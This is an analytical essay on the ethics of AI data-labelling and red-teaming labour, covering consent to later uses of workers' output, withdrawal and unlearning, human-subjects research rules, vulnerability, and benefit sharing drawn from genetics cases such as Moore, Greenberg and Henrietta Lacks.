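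Robots can weld and spray-paint but still struggle to handle cloth, so footage of skilled hands is valuable. It is like the demonstrations labellers write for chatbots, except that the model learns from a person's movements instead of their words.

If the tailors were right, the factory hid how the footage might be used and gave them a false reason for wearing the cameras. It led them to expect a pay rise, when the footage might help build machines that could replace them. Even if they wore the cameras willingly, they could not have consented to that use. They might have agreed to an honest proposal that included a bonus, but they never received one.

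### A red-teamer whose transcripts reach the military

Suppose a vendor hires a red-teamer to make a chatbot safer. It warns her that she will have to write racist abuse and violent threats, shows her samples, and offers her $50 an hour and counselling. She agrees, and signs a contract that gives the vendor all rights in the transcripts. A year later, without telling her, the vendor licenses them to a company that trains software to scan private messages for an intelligence agency.

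The labeller's consent to the task and the disturbing material looks valid, but her consent to the later use doesn't, even though the contract allowed the sale. Consent requires the vendor to disclose only the facts that matter to her decision. Medical law has two tests of whether a fact matters. The first is whether a reasonable person in her position would want to know it, and the second is whether she in particular would. Many people refuse military or surveillance work on grounds of conscience, so a reasonable person would want to know about this use. The vendor can't know whether she would without asking her.

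The omission may also undermine her consent to the disturbing material. If she put up with nightmares because she believed she was protecting chatbot users, that purpose was part of what she agreed to. If she did it for the money, her consent to the material is probably still valid.

Even if the vendor had promised the client secrecy, it could have told her that the buyer worked in intelligence without naming the agency. If it didn't know about the sale when she signed, it could have warned her then that buyers might include armed forces, or asked her again before selling. Few people would read a warning buried in forty pages of terms, so it would count as disclosure only in a technical sense.

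Parts of this case have already happened. Dias cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, a data work company that supplied a secret unit called Big Safari. Wilkins (2025), in *AI Surveillance Startup Caught Using Sweatshop Workers to Monitor US Residents*, describes workers in the Philippines who handled data for Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers to police. Scale AI serves both chatbot developers and the US Department of War, and Rijo reports that the ceiling on its agreement with the department rose to $500 million in May 2026. None of this shows that a vendor has passed red-team transcripts from a chatbot project to an army, but if one did, the workers would probably not find out.

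### Whether poverty makes consent involuntary

One Outlier worker told The Guardian that "many people really needed this job, myself included". Some would argue that a choice is voluntary only if the person had an acceptable alternative, and that someone who labels graphic text to pay the rent had none.

This test is too strict. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative either, yet surgeons rightly treat the patient's consent as valid. If need alone made consent invalid, poor people could never validly accept a job, and a company that took the principle seriously would stop hiring them, which would leave them worse off.

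It makes more sense to ask where the pressure to consent comes from. A vendor that offers work to an unemployed person adds an option, even if the pay is bad. The deal may still be unfair, because the vendor can use the person's need to keep pay low, but better pay would fix that. A vendor that threatens to dismiss workers unless they consent is taking an option away. Some of the US workers surveyed by the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity said they faced this threat over consent forms for sensitive content. When people have given up other work and come to depend on the wage, the threat puts them under pressure that the employer has created. A right to refuse without dismissal would fix that, but higher pay would not.

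Poverty also makes the other elements of consent more important. A worker without savings who discovers on the first day that the job is not the translation work they were promised may have to stay, so an honest description beforehand matters more to them than to someone with savings, who can leave.

### Withdrawal after training

In medical research, participants can normally leave a study at any time. A data worker can also stop working, but stopping doesn't affect labels that the developer already has.

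Withdrawal could also mean that the developer deletes the person's labels from the stored dataset so that no future model learns from them. This is fairly easy if each label still has a worker's identifier attached, but nearly impossible if someone has removed the identifiers or published the dataset for others to copy.

Removing the labels' effect on a finished model is much harder. During training, each label slightly changes a very large number of the model's parameters, and later labels change the same parameters again, so no part of the model corresponds to one worker's opinions. The reliable method is to train again without the data. This may be practical for a reward model, which needs little computation to train. But the main model has also learned from the reward model's scores, so the developer would have to repeat that training too. If other models used the labels as a guide for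 labelling millions more examples, the developer would have to redo those labels as well. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they remove all of the data's effect.

Removing one worker's labels may bring that worker very little benefit, because it would hardly change how the model behaves. Each of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors supplied 2.5 per cent of its comparisons on average, and an equal share among the 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms would be 0.002 per cent. Removal might still matter to someone who objects on principle to having helped.

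The law gives workers only limited help. People in the EU can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, but this doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If a company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent, the worker can only object, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. In its 2025 policy, Scale AI told workers they could withdraw any consent they had given, but named no purpose that depended on consent.

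Because withdrawal gives workers so little protection, the original permission matters more. One-time consent, given at signing for a single named project, is the easiest to understand, but the developer must find the worker again before any new use, which may be impossible a year after a mass layoff. Biobanks, which store human samples for research, often use broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future studies and an ethics board reviews each one. A labelling contract that transfers all rights for any purpose is broader still and has no such board. Renewable consent, in which an app asks the person about each new use, gives them the most control, but busy people would soon approve the frequent requests without reading them.

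A mixture of broad and specific consent would probably suit labelling best. Workers could give broad permission for training and testing commercial models, and separately accept or refuse a few uses that people are known to object to, such as weapons, policing and the public release of their voice or face. The vendor would record the answers with each label and ask again only about uses outside these categories. Developers already track the licences on their datasets, so adding a few fields would not be a great burden. The vendor would also have to offer enough other projects for workers to refuse military work without losing their jobs.

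### The comparison with ordinary employees

One could reply that most employees have no say in how others use their work. Someone who makes steel doesn't choose whether it becomes a bridge or a tank, and a programmer can't withdraw code after resigning. Technology companies treat their own staff this way. In April 2026 Meta began recording keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents on its US employees' computers to train AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

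The reply succeeds against the demand that labellers approve every use of their labels. No other workforce has such a right, and the reasons for strict consent in medicine, such as the risk of injury from an experiment, don't apply to ranking two answers about career advice. The reply is a much weaker defence of hidden clients or unannounced graphic content. The steelworker knows who the employer is and roughly what the mill sells. Google employees could protest in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, because they had found out about it, but a labeller who knows a project only by its code name can't resign in protest at the client.

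Vendors are also badly placed to compare labellers to employees, who give up control over later uses of their work. Silva quotes Scale AI's description of the workers on Remotasks as "independent contractors who choose when and how much they work". Independent contractors in other trades often control later uses. A freelance photographer can license a picture to a magazine and charge again when an advertiser wants it. A vendor that still compared labellers to employees would have to explain why they don't also get a guaranteed minimum wage and paid waiting time.

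## Whether research-ethics rules on human subjects and vulnerability apply

Labelling is sometimes part of an experiment as well as a job, and comparing labellers to employees overlooks this. People who take part in experiments have protections that ordinary workers lack, such as an independent committee that checks the risks before anyone signs up. In the United States these protections come from the Common Rule, a federal regulation that has influenced research ethics in many other countries.

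### The Common Rule applied to three tasks

The US Common Rule (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017) covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. Nearly all American universities also apply it to their other studies, but a private developer spending its own money usually has no duty to follow it. The rule applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that collects preference labels only to improve its chatbot is probably not doing research in this sense, but it may be if it also plans to publish what it learns, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

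A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information, either by interacting with the person and then using or analysing the information, or by handling private information that identifies the person. Almost every labelling task involves interaction and use, so whether labellers are human subjects usually depends on whether the information is about them.

Suppose a university team with a federal grant pays someone to mark which photographs contain a bicycle. The answers are about the photographs, so the worker isn't a human subject. That could change if the team kept the worker's account ID. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) points out that an ID on Amazon's Mechanical Turk is linked to a name and a bank account, and that searching for it online can bring up the worker's product reviews.

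Ranking answers by personal preference is harder to classify, and American institutions disagree about similar cases. Under University of Washington guidance quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, questions about what people think are usually about the people themselves. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) reports that Whittier College's review board takes a narrower view, under which interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count as human subjects research because the questions are about the menus. Much depends on the instructions. Workers who pick the more accurate of two answers are judging the answers, much like the worker looking for bicycles, but those who pick the answer they would rather receive are also revealing their taste. If the researchers then compare the tastes of older and younger workers, the workers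 are clearly subjects.

If a team pays people to red-team a chatbot and measures their distress, the attack transcripts are mainly about the model, but the distress scores are about the workers. The workers become human subjects once the team analyses those scores to learn how red-teaming affects people. The study would probably need a fuller review than most labelling does. The Common Rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions", but only if the researchers have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing, and a task that involves typing racist abuse would be unlikely to meet that condition.

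The rule wouldn't apply if a vendor took the same measurements only to decide who needed a break, because the vendor would be looking after its staff. It also wouldn't apply to a vendor that ignored distress altogether. The rule therefore protects people from the risks of being studied, which are only loosely related to the risks of the work.

### Data from workers and data about workers

Kaushik and colleagues argue that most people who label training data are closer to research staff than to subjects. They point to cases where researchers and crowdworkers, who do small tasks on online platforms, have done identical work. In one project, crowdworkers edited texts so that a different label would fit, and in a later project researchers made the same kind of edits. Nobody would say those researchers were experimenting on themselves, so if the classification depends on the activity rather than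 on who does it, the crowdworkers weren't subjects either. They supplied the information, but it wasn't about them. Without this distinction, every laboratory assistant who passed a measurement to a colleague would absurdly count as a human subject.

The argument works well for labelling bicycles but less well for some preference labels, because a researcher in San Francisco can't stand in for a Breton speaker or a representative sample of the public. Kaushik and colleagues count crowdworkers as subjects when researchers analyse data about them as representatives of a wider population. Their reasoning suggests that labellers are also subjects when a developer wants their labels because of who they are. InstructGPT's contractors look more like research staff, because OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

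Experiments on how to organise labelling are the clearest cases of human subjects research. In one that Kaushik helped run, some workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. Others earned the same plus 15 cents more for each question that fooled a model. The team compared the two groups' questions to see how the task affected the workers' behaviour, so the data was about the workers. But *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's review board considered building crowdsourced language datasets exempt from its oversight, even when this involved experiments on collection methods.

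Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect data and publish it with anonymous worker codes, without studying the workers. A second team can then analyse the workers' behaviour without contacting them. The two studies might not need ethics review, although a single team that did both would need it. Something like this happened in 2019, when researchers trained models on public datasets to predict which worker had written a given text.

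They propose changing the Common Rule so that it treats releasing such data the same way as analysing it. They also want boards to consider related studies together when one team splits its own project in two. The first change could matter for preference labels because developers often reuse public collections of them, but neither change would apply to companies outside the Common Rule.

### Harms that fair pay leaves in place

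Shmueli and colleagues argued that decent pay does not settle the ethics of crowdsourcing. They reviewed 703 papers that had used crowdworkers, all from leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, and found that 122 mentioned payment and 14 mentioned ethics review. Some of the other teams may have had a review without mentioning it, but a gap this large suggests that few researchers thought it was worth reporting.

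Some of the harms reported among annotators have little to do with wages. More than 20 years ago, staff who annotated broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, reported nightmares about the work. Labelling can also expose private information about workers. Someone who decides whether a post is hate speech may reveal their politics, and Mechanical Turk automatically records how long they took. Workers in many unpleasant jobs accept higher pay as compensation, but annotators can only weigh pay against risks they know about. Higher pay also doesn't stop a researcher from publishing a worker's account number.

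*Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, cites *Beyond Fair Pay* for the view that all crowdworkers are human subjects, as do Kaushik and colleagues. But *Beyond Fair Pay* calls their status a grey area and warns that a blanket rule could put universities at a disadvantage to companies that face no ethics review. It mainly recommends that researchers weigh the risks to workers whether or not the law requires a review. Kaushik and colleagues agree that people who aren't subjects still need protection, but want it to come from employment law.

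### Vulnerability as a list and as layers

In research ethics, people are vulnerable when they face a higher risk of being wronged or harmed because they cannot protect their own interests. The Common Rule addresses vulnerability mainly by listing groups. Review boards must require extra safeguards when a study is likely to include people whom others could easily pressure or tempt into taking part. The rule's examples are prisoners, children, people whose ability to make decisions is impaired, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. McKendree University's *Vulnerable Populations* shows that an earlier version of the rule also named pregnant women.

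The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that lists of vulnerable groups attach a permanent label to people. Luna proposed in 2009 thinking of vulnerability as layers. A person can have several, and each comes from a particular circumstance and can disappear when that circumstance changes. Luna later added that some layers set off others, and that the layers that do so deserve attention first.

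A refugee in Nairobi who labels violent text isn't on the Common Rule's list of vulnerable groups as a refugee, though she probably counts as economically disadvantaged. A review board should therefore add safeguards, but the rule doesn't specify which ones. Looking for layers of vulnerability is more useful. Her work permit may depend on the vendor, which can matter a great deal, as it did for African moderators whose employers let their permits expire. This dependence triggers other layers, because someone who fears the police can't easily complain about pay or refuse a task. If she fled a war, descriptions of killing may also affect her more than they affect her colleagues. Higher pay alone wouldn't solve either problem, but a permit that stayed valid when she changed employers would deal with the first, and a right to skip war material would help with the second.

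A doctor who writes medical grading rules for $100 an hour fits none of the listed groups. As long as she has a hospital salary, she can turn down a bad project. If she leaves the hospital for platform work, the vendor's power to suspend her without explanation becomes a real threat, which adds a layer of vulnerability. Another would be added if a project had her test a chatbot's advice on suicide a month after a patient had killed himself. But she can probably remove both layers by going back to the hospital, while the refugee can't remove hers by changing jobs.

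The layered account of vulnerability is hard to apply because everyone has some layers. Kurihara, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, even call all research participants vulnerable by definition, partly because they know less than the researchers. A vendor with thousands of workers can't investigate each one's life, and questions about trauma or immigration status would be intrusive. Examining the job would be more practical. A vendor can find out whether anyone would lose a permit if they lost a project, and can let every worker skip violent material without giving a reason.

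Lists of vulnerable groups can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Kurihara and colleagues describe how researchers routinely excluded such groups from medical studies, which left doctors with little evidence about how to treat them. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) changed its guidelines for health research in 2016, so researchers now need a good reason to exclude these groups. Similarly, a vendor that avoided hiring refugees because they were vulnerable would protect them from graphic text but also deprive them of an income.

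### The Declaration of Helsinki since 2000

The Common Rule gives participants no claim on the results of a study. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' organisations, publishes the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of principles for medical research. For a few years, starting with the text adopted in 2000, the declaration did include the principle that every patient in a study should be assured of access afterwards to the best treatment the study had identified.

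Drug companies objected that they couldn't supply a treatment straight after a trial because regulators would not yet have approved it. Investigators may not even know for several months which patients received the treatment (Palacios, 2013, *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki*). The World Medical Association responded with a note of clarification, included in its *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004). Instead of promising treatment, researchers now had to consider access to it "or access to other appropriate care" while planning the study, and describe the arrangements for an ethics committee.

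The 2008 version of the Declaration of Helsinki entitled patients to share in any benefits from the study. The wording quoted in Dauda and Dierickx's *Viewing benefit sharing in global health research* lists the treatment itself as only one example, alongside "other appropriate care or benefits". The World Medical Association presented this as a stand against industry pressure in its press release *WMA reaffirms Primacy of Patients in Medical Research*. The Latin American bioethics network RedBioética UNESCO (2024) instead says the 2008 and 2013 versions loosened protection, though it still prefers the Declaration to other international standards.

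In 2013 the World Medical Association divided responsibility for post-trial access among sponsors, researchers and host governments, and limited it to participants who still needed the treatment. *When the Trial Ends*, an article on psychedelic research, criticises this wording for not specifying who should do what, which makes it less likely that anyone will act.

The current version, adopted in October 2024, is somewhat firmer. Sponsors and researchers must arrange post-trial provisions before a trial starts, though a health system or government may deliver them, and an ethics committee must approve any exception. Kurihara and colleagues had criticised the draft for allowing exceptions at all. The new text's account of vulnerability is close to Luna's, in that the causes may be fixed or may change with the context. Researchers must weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the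 harm of including them. Research on people in especially vulnerable situations must address their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results.

None of this binds an AI developer, and a finished chatbot is not much like a treatment. Labellers can often use the chatbot for free, and they don't depend on it as a patient may depend on a trial drug to avoid a relapse. Even the promise of 2000 was made to patients, in a part of the Declaration about research combined with medical care, and did not clearly cover healthy volunteers, whose position is closer to a labeller's. The phrase "other appropriate care" is more relevant. If a red-teamer's nightmares continue after the project ends, the work has caused a medical need, and the developer could have arranged counselling in advance.

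### Reasonable availability and fair benefits

The Declaration's promise concerned individual patients, but a company can also treat a whole community unfairly, for example by testing a drug in a poor country and selling it only in rich ones. Earlier CIOMS guidelines tried to prevent this by requiring "reasonable availability", which meant that before the research began, the sponsor had to commit to making any successful product reasonably available to the population on which it was tested. Dauda and Dierickx report a strict reading of the guidelines, under which research is exploitative if there is reason to believe the sponsor will not make the product reasonably available.

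Ethicists and researchers who met in Malawi in 2001 proposed replacing this requirement with a "fair benefits" framework. They argued that exploitation depends on how much a community receives, not on the kind of benefit. A new vaccine may be worth little to a village with more urgent diseases, and an early safety trial may never lead to a product. Under their framework, the community could accept training, clinics or a share of the revenue instead. It would judge for itself whether the whole package was fair, using a public record of what other communities had received.

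Alex London, who co-wrote the crowdworker paper, and Kevin Zollman objected in 2010 that letting communities negotiate benefits with research sponsors works like an auction. If a sponsor can choose among several poor communities, each has a reason to accept less than the others, and the resulting deal may be bad even though everyone agreed to it.

Reasonable availability would be too easy to satisfy for labelling. Kenyans can already use ChatGPT, but that does little for someone who earned $1.32 an hour helping to make it safer. The fair benefits framework is closer to the real issue of how much workers receive for what they contribute and risk. But London and Zollman's objection is probably even stronger here, because online work is easier to move to another country than a clinical trial. A public record of pay would show workers what others earn, but it wouldn't stop a vendor from going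 to whoever accepts the least.

### Paying too much and paying too little

Research ethicists have also long worried that paying people too much can be an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment about risk. University of Virginia guidance, quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, allows payment for participants' time and inconvenience as long as it doesn't become an undue inducement. People who worry about exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone even if both sides gain, usually want higher payment.

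When participants are poor, avoiding undue inducement can conflict with avoiding exploitation. Suppose a developer offers $50 an hour for red-teaming in Kenya. A worker could earn $250, a typical month's pay for data work there, in five hours. An ethics board that feared undue inducement might tell the developer to offer less, but lower pay would make the project look more like exploitation.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2004 that this conflict is mostly an illusion. In his view, a high payment does harm only if it leads someone to misjudge a serious risk and accept it. But a review board should reject any study with unreasonable risks, whatever it pays, and has little reason to keep payments low in the studies it approves. Two randomised trials published in 2021 give this argument some support. Scott Halpern and colleagues offered American patients up to $500 to join real studies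 and found no evidence that the money acted as an undue inducement. Because the trials studied American patients, their results are only suggestive for red-teamers in Nairobi.

Emanuel's argument is convincing for most labelling, because high pay for a task such as ranking career advice harms nobody. It is less conclusive for graphic material, where the risk varies from person to person and someone might hide past trauma to get a well-paid job. But cutting pay would be a bad solution, since those who most needed the money would still apply. Limiting daily exposure and offering harmless tasks at the same pay would be better.

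Dauda and Dierickx say that research ethics strongly discourages money as an incentive, and suggest that sponsors who take biological resources from a community should improve its health services and infrastructure in return. A clinic may be a sensible return for a plant sample, but it can't replace wages for labellers, who took the job to earn money.

### What a review board could change

A review board under the Common Rule has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. It could read the graphic material before any worker did, observe how the vendor obtained consent, and stop a project that caused unexpected serious harm. The researchers would have to tell workers the purpose of the project, not just its code name, explain the foreseeable risks, and let them stop without penalty. Consent forms cannot make subjects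 give up legal rights, so they could not include a waiver of collective legal action like the one reported in Brazil.

The board could do much less about what happens afterwards. Researchers can pass on data without asking again once they have removed the identifiers, provided the consent form mentioned the possibility. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A red-teamer who objected to military use of her transcripts might therefore get little help from the board. The rule mentions profit sharing only for biological samples. Where appropriate, researchers must tell donors whether they will get a share, but they don't have to offer one.

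Review would also take time. Shmueli and colleagues expect most crowdsourced language tasks to qualify for an exemption, but researchers can't grant it to themselves, so someone else would still have to examine every project. For bicycle labelling, review would add a lot of paperwork and almost no protection.

The objection that labour law fits better is strong, because most of the documented problems are labour problems. Workers wait without pay and lose their accounts without explanation whether or not anyone publishes a paper about them. The Common Rule contains no minimum wage and no protection against dismissal, and labellers don't elect review board members as they might elect a union representative. But many labellers don't have these rights under labour law either. As *Ethics Whitepaper* points out, crowdworkers can't sue or complain to government agencies as typical employees in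 many rich countries can.

Developers could still borrow the most useful part of research ethics, an independent check before the work begins, for red-teaming and labelling graphic text. If a team also measures workers' distress to publish the results, the workers are also research subjects and should have the protections of both roles.

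## What benefit sharing means, and how human genetics has tried it

Benefit sharing means giving the people who contribute to research a share of what it produces, such as money, new medicines, training or knowledge. An ethics board can stop a harmful project but has little influence over the money a successful one earns. Benefit sharing entered international law in 1992 through a treaty on plants, animals and microbes, which left out human material. Geneticists therefore had to decide for themselves what they owed the people whose blood and tissue they used, and some disputes over this went to court.

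### Two ideas of a fair share

*Benefit Sharing* (Schroeder, 2019) separates two ideas behind the term. Fairness in exchange requires that people who contribute to a joint undertaking get a fair return. Aristotle's examples were sales, loans and rents. On this view, someone who contributed nothing to a research project has no claim on its results. Distributive fairness requires society to spread gains fairly, whoever contributed. Schroeder links it to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that better-off people could justly expect more only under arrangements that also improved the prospects of the worst-off.

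Imagine a developer sets aside $1 million from a chatbot it trained to answer in Swahili. Under fairness in exchange, the money would go to the people who supplied the Swahili labels. If there were 500, each would get $2,000, and a nurse in Mombasa who had never labelled anything would get nothing. Under distributive fairness, the nurse's claim is as good as a labeller's. But $1 million divided among Kenya's more than 50 million people comes to less than two cents each, so the developer would have to spend it on something people can share, such as clinics.

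The two ideas can also lead to different conclusions about who should get more. A New York lawyer who wrote valuable grading rules for $200 an hour may have a strong claim under fairness in exchange, but distributive fairness gives no reason to pay the lawyer ahead of an unemployed Kenyan.

Schroeder finds distributive fairness inspiring but says it is unclear how to put it into practice. Fairness in exchange at least ties the duty to share benefits to a particular event, such as handing over a sample, but Schroeder reports few successes with this approach too.

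### Wages, compensation, charity and ownership

Benefit sharing differs from wages, compensation, charity and ownership. Take someone in Nairobi who labels violent text for a safety filter. Her wage pays for her time, and she earns it even if the filter never works. If the text makes her ill, compensation makes up for the harm, whether or not the developer profits. If the developer builds a school near her home out of generosity, that is charity, and the developer could have chosen not to build it. If she owned the labels, she could stop the developer from using them or sell them to a competitor.

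Benefit sharing gives her, or a group she belongs to, part of the gain because the filter she helped make turned out to be valuable. She doesn't need to have suffered an injury or to own anything. Benefit sharing can overlap with wages, for example when a contract includes a bonus that depends on sales.

Exploitation doesn't always call for benefit sharing. If a vendor exploits a worker by paying her too little for an hour's work, fairness might require only a higher wage.

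Schroeder lists monetary benefits such as a fee for each sample, royalties, research funding and joint ownership of patents, and non-monetary ones such as a place in the research team, training, and research on problems that matter to the contributors. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics adds healthcare, access to scientific knowledge and acknowledgement. Data labellers could receive a royalty each time a vendor resold a dataset they had labelled, a model that worked well in their own language, or training that qualified generalists for expert rates. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors a non-monetary benefit, acknowledgement, when it thanked them by name.

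### The Human Genome Organisation's 1 to 3 per cent

The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO) is an international association of genetic researchers. By 2000, private companies were spending more on genetic research than governments were. The HUGO Ethics Committee's *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000) recommended that profit-making bodies dedicate a percentage of their annual net profit, "e.g., 1-3%", to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian work.

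The committee wanted all humanity to share in the benefits of genetic research, including people who took no part in it. It asked researchers to discuss benefits with communities in advance, and said that communities could receive medical care, schools or clean water even if the research made no profit. It said participants should at least be thanked and told the general results.

In an editorial for the journal Science, Berg, Cantu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, defended the committee's proposal with three arguments:

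- People share 99.9 per cent of their genetic makeup, so in the interests of solidarity they owe one another a share in common goods such as health.
- International law treats the sea, the air and space as common resources, and could treat the human genome as another.
- When a powerful organisation stands to make a large profit from material that much less powerful people provide, there is a risk of exploitation, which benefit sharing can address.

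The arguments from solidarity and common heritage depend on the shared genome, so they don't apply well to preference labels, which people make rather than inherit. A language is more like the genome. Breton, for example, belongs to all its speakers, including those who never rate an answer, so a developer that profits from a model that writes good Breton might owe something to all of them. The argument about unequal power applies more easily to preference labels, but it supports paying the weaker party to the deal rather than humanity in general.

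Berg and colleagues anticipated the objection that companies already share their profits by paying tax. They answered that everyone has a civic duty to pay tax, and that companies involved in human health have special obligations beyond it. A chatbot developer could accept that argument but say it doesn't apply to them because they are not a health company.

A percentage of net profit also produces nothing when there is no profit. This was already a practical problem, because the members of the American biotechnology industry's trade association had together lost $5 billion the year before. The committee could not enforce its figure either. Chadwick, who had since become its chair, acknowledged in *HUGO Ethics Committee* (2005) that the committee's recommendations carried no sanctions, and valued them more for the debate they started. Berg and colleagues could point to one company already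 doing something similar, Newfound Genomics in Canada, which gave 1 per cent of its net profits to a charitable trust for the general population.

### Why HUGO opposed paying participants

Because it worried about undue inducement, the committee also said that nobody should gain financially from taking part in genetic research. Researchers could reimburse people for their time, inconvenience and expenses, but promised benefits should not persuade anyone to join.

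This rule makes some sense for a person who gives blood once and earns a living elsewhere, but much less for a data worker. A vendor that followed it literally could treat $1.32 an hour as reimbursement for time and send any surplus to a hospital. The hospital might do a lot of good, but the workers would in effect be funding it with pay they could have had.

The committee also worried about dividing communities. In rare cases, a family or tribe carries an unusual gene that leads to a treatment for someone else's disease. The committee thought that every member of the group could then receive benefits, because rewarding only those who took part might cause resentment. Chance partly determines which of the relatives who carry the gene gave the sample. But a labeller who has spent 400 hours ranking answers has done work that her neighbours haven't, and they probably wouldn't resent her for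 being paid more.

### Moore v. Regents of the University of California

In 1976, doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, used Moore's cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that keeps reproducing in the laboratory, and the university patented it in 1984. Moore had been travelling from Seattle for follow-up appointments at which Golde took more samples. Moore sued, alleging that Golde had hidden the research and his financial interest in it.

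In 1990 the Supreme Court of California allowed part of the case to go ahead. It held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect their medical judgment. But it rejected Moore's claim for conversion, which means wrongfully taking or using someone else's property.

The majority found no precedent for treating removed cells as the patient's property, and noted that California law already limited what patients could do with removed tissue. They also reasoned that the patented cell line differed from the cells in Moore's body because producing it took inventive effort. In practical terms, they worried most that conversion doesn't require fault. A researcher who obtained cells in good faith from another laboratory could be liable for a defect in consent that they had no way of discovering, which might discourage useful research. The majority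 thought a duty to disclose would protect patients without this risk, and that the legislature could create wider rights.

Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, pointing out that a right to disclosure lets a patient refuse commercial use but not agree to it on condition of receiving a share of the proceeds. The same gap exists in labelling. A vendor could obtain valid consent by telling its workers about every client and every later use, without paying them more.

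*Moore* isn't binding outside California. In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland said that no other state supreme court had squarely decided whether people keep a property interest in tissue after its removal.

### Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital

Canavan disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually kills in childhood. From the late 1980s, families with affected children gave tissue to the researcher Reuben Matalon, helped him find other families and contributed money. Matalon's team identified the gene in 1993. His employer, Miami Children's Hospital, obtained a patent and began to restrict genetic tests and charge for them. The families had expected tests to be cheap and widely available, and several of them sued, along with patient groups.

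In 2003 a federal court in Florida dismissed most of the families' claims. It declined to hold researchers in this situation to a doctor's duty to disclose financial interests, partly because it feared that donors would gain too much power over how research proceeded. It also held that the families had no property interest in tissue they had freely donated for research.

The court did allow a claim for unjust enrichment, which applies when someone unfairly keeps a benefit without paying for it. The families had put time and money, as well as samples, into a continuing collaboration to find the gene. The parties then settled, so the court never decided what the families should have received. The hospital kept the right to charge for clinical tests but let scientists use the gene for research without a fee.

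The families' effort helped their claim, and labellers also put in effort. But labellers usually sign a contract that sets their pay and transfers the rights, and American courts generally reject unjust enrichment claims over matters that a valid contract covers. A labeller would first have to show that the contract was invalid or didn't cover the use in question.

### PXE International's contracts

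In 1994, Sharon and Patrick Terry learned that their two children had pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE), a rare inherited condition that can damage the skin, eyes and arteries. They founded a charity, PXE International, which collected blood and tissue from patients and kept the samples in its own bank. To use the samples, researchers had to sign a contract that gave the charity a share in any resulting patents and influence over how scientists used any discoveries.

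Scientists working with the charity identified the gene in 2000. The resulting patent listed Sharon Terry as a co-inventor, and she assigned her rights to the charity. The Canavan families had made many of the same contributions but left the terms unsettled until after the discovery, when the hospital already held the patent.

Part of PXE International's protection would be weaker today, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. The contracts would still be useful, since the charity could refuse to supply samples to researchers who didn't accept its terms.

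Labellers could copy this only if they had something that was hard to get elsewhere. PXE patients are rare, and the charity had brought many of them together. Twenty specialists in an unusual cancer might manage the same by keeping the rights to a set of medical grading rules and licensing them to several developers. If generalists tried it, the vendor would probably hire other people.

### The settlements over Henrietta Lacks's cells

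In 1951 surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital took tissue from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. She died that year at 31. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to keep growing indefinitely in a laboratory, and researchers have used them for work ranging from the polio vaccine to HIV treatments. Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cell line, but many other organisations have.

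Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued four companies. It reached confidential settlements with Thermo Fisher in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March 2026. The case against Ultragenyx was continuing when *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) was published, and the estate's lawyers at Seeger Weiss also list it as active. According to *The immortal life of Henrietta Lacks lawsuits gets a bit shorter* (Witte, 2026), the estate had asked for all of Novartis's net profits from commercialising the cells, but outsiders can't tell how close it came to getting them because the settlement is confidential.

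The most informative document is the Maryland court's 2024 opinion refusing to dismiss the claim against Ultragenyx. At that stage the court had to assume that the estate's allegations were true, so it did not find that the company had done anything wrong. In a later order, *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (Boardman, 2025), the judge rejected another attempt to end the case before trial.

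Ultragenyx argued that it was too far removed from what happened in 1951. The court replied that this distance could affect how much the estate recovered, but not whether it could sue. It also held that the benefit Lacks had conferred was the cells, and that Ultragenyx's profits were not a separate benefit, although they might help show what the cells were worth. The estate had cited a $200 million licensing deal, but it will not automatically get that money even if it wins.

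The court didn't have to decide whether Lacks owned the tissue. It relied partly on the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which gives the example of a doctor who secretly sells a patient's blood samples for $25,000. The patient can recover the $25,000 even in a state where he has no property claim to the blood. In another example, a pharmacy violates its customers' privacy by selling their records to a national chain, and the customers can recover what either company made from the records.

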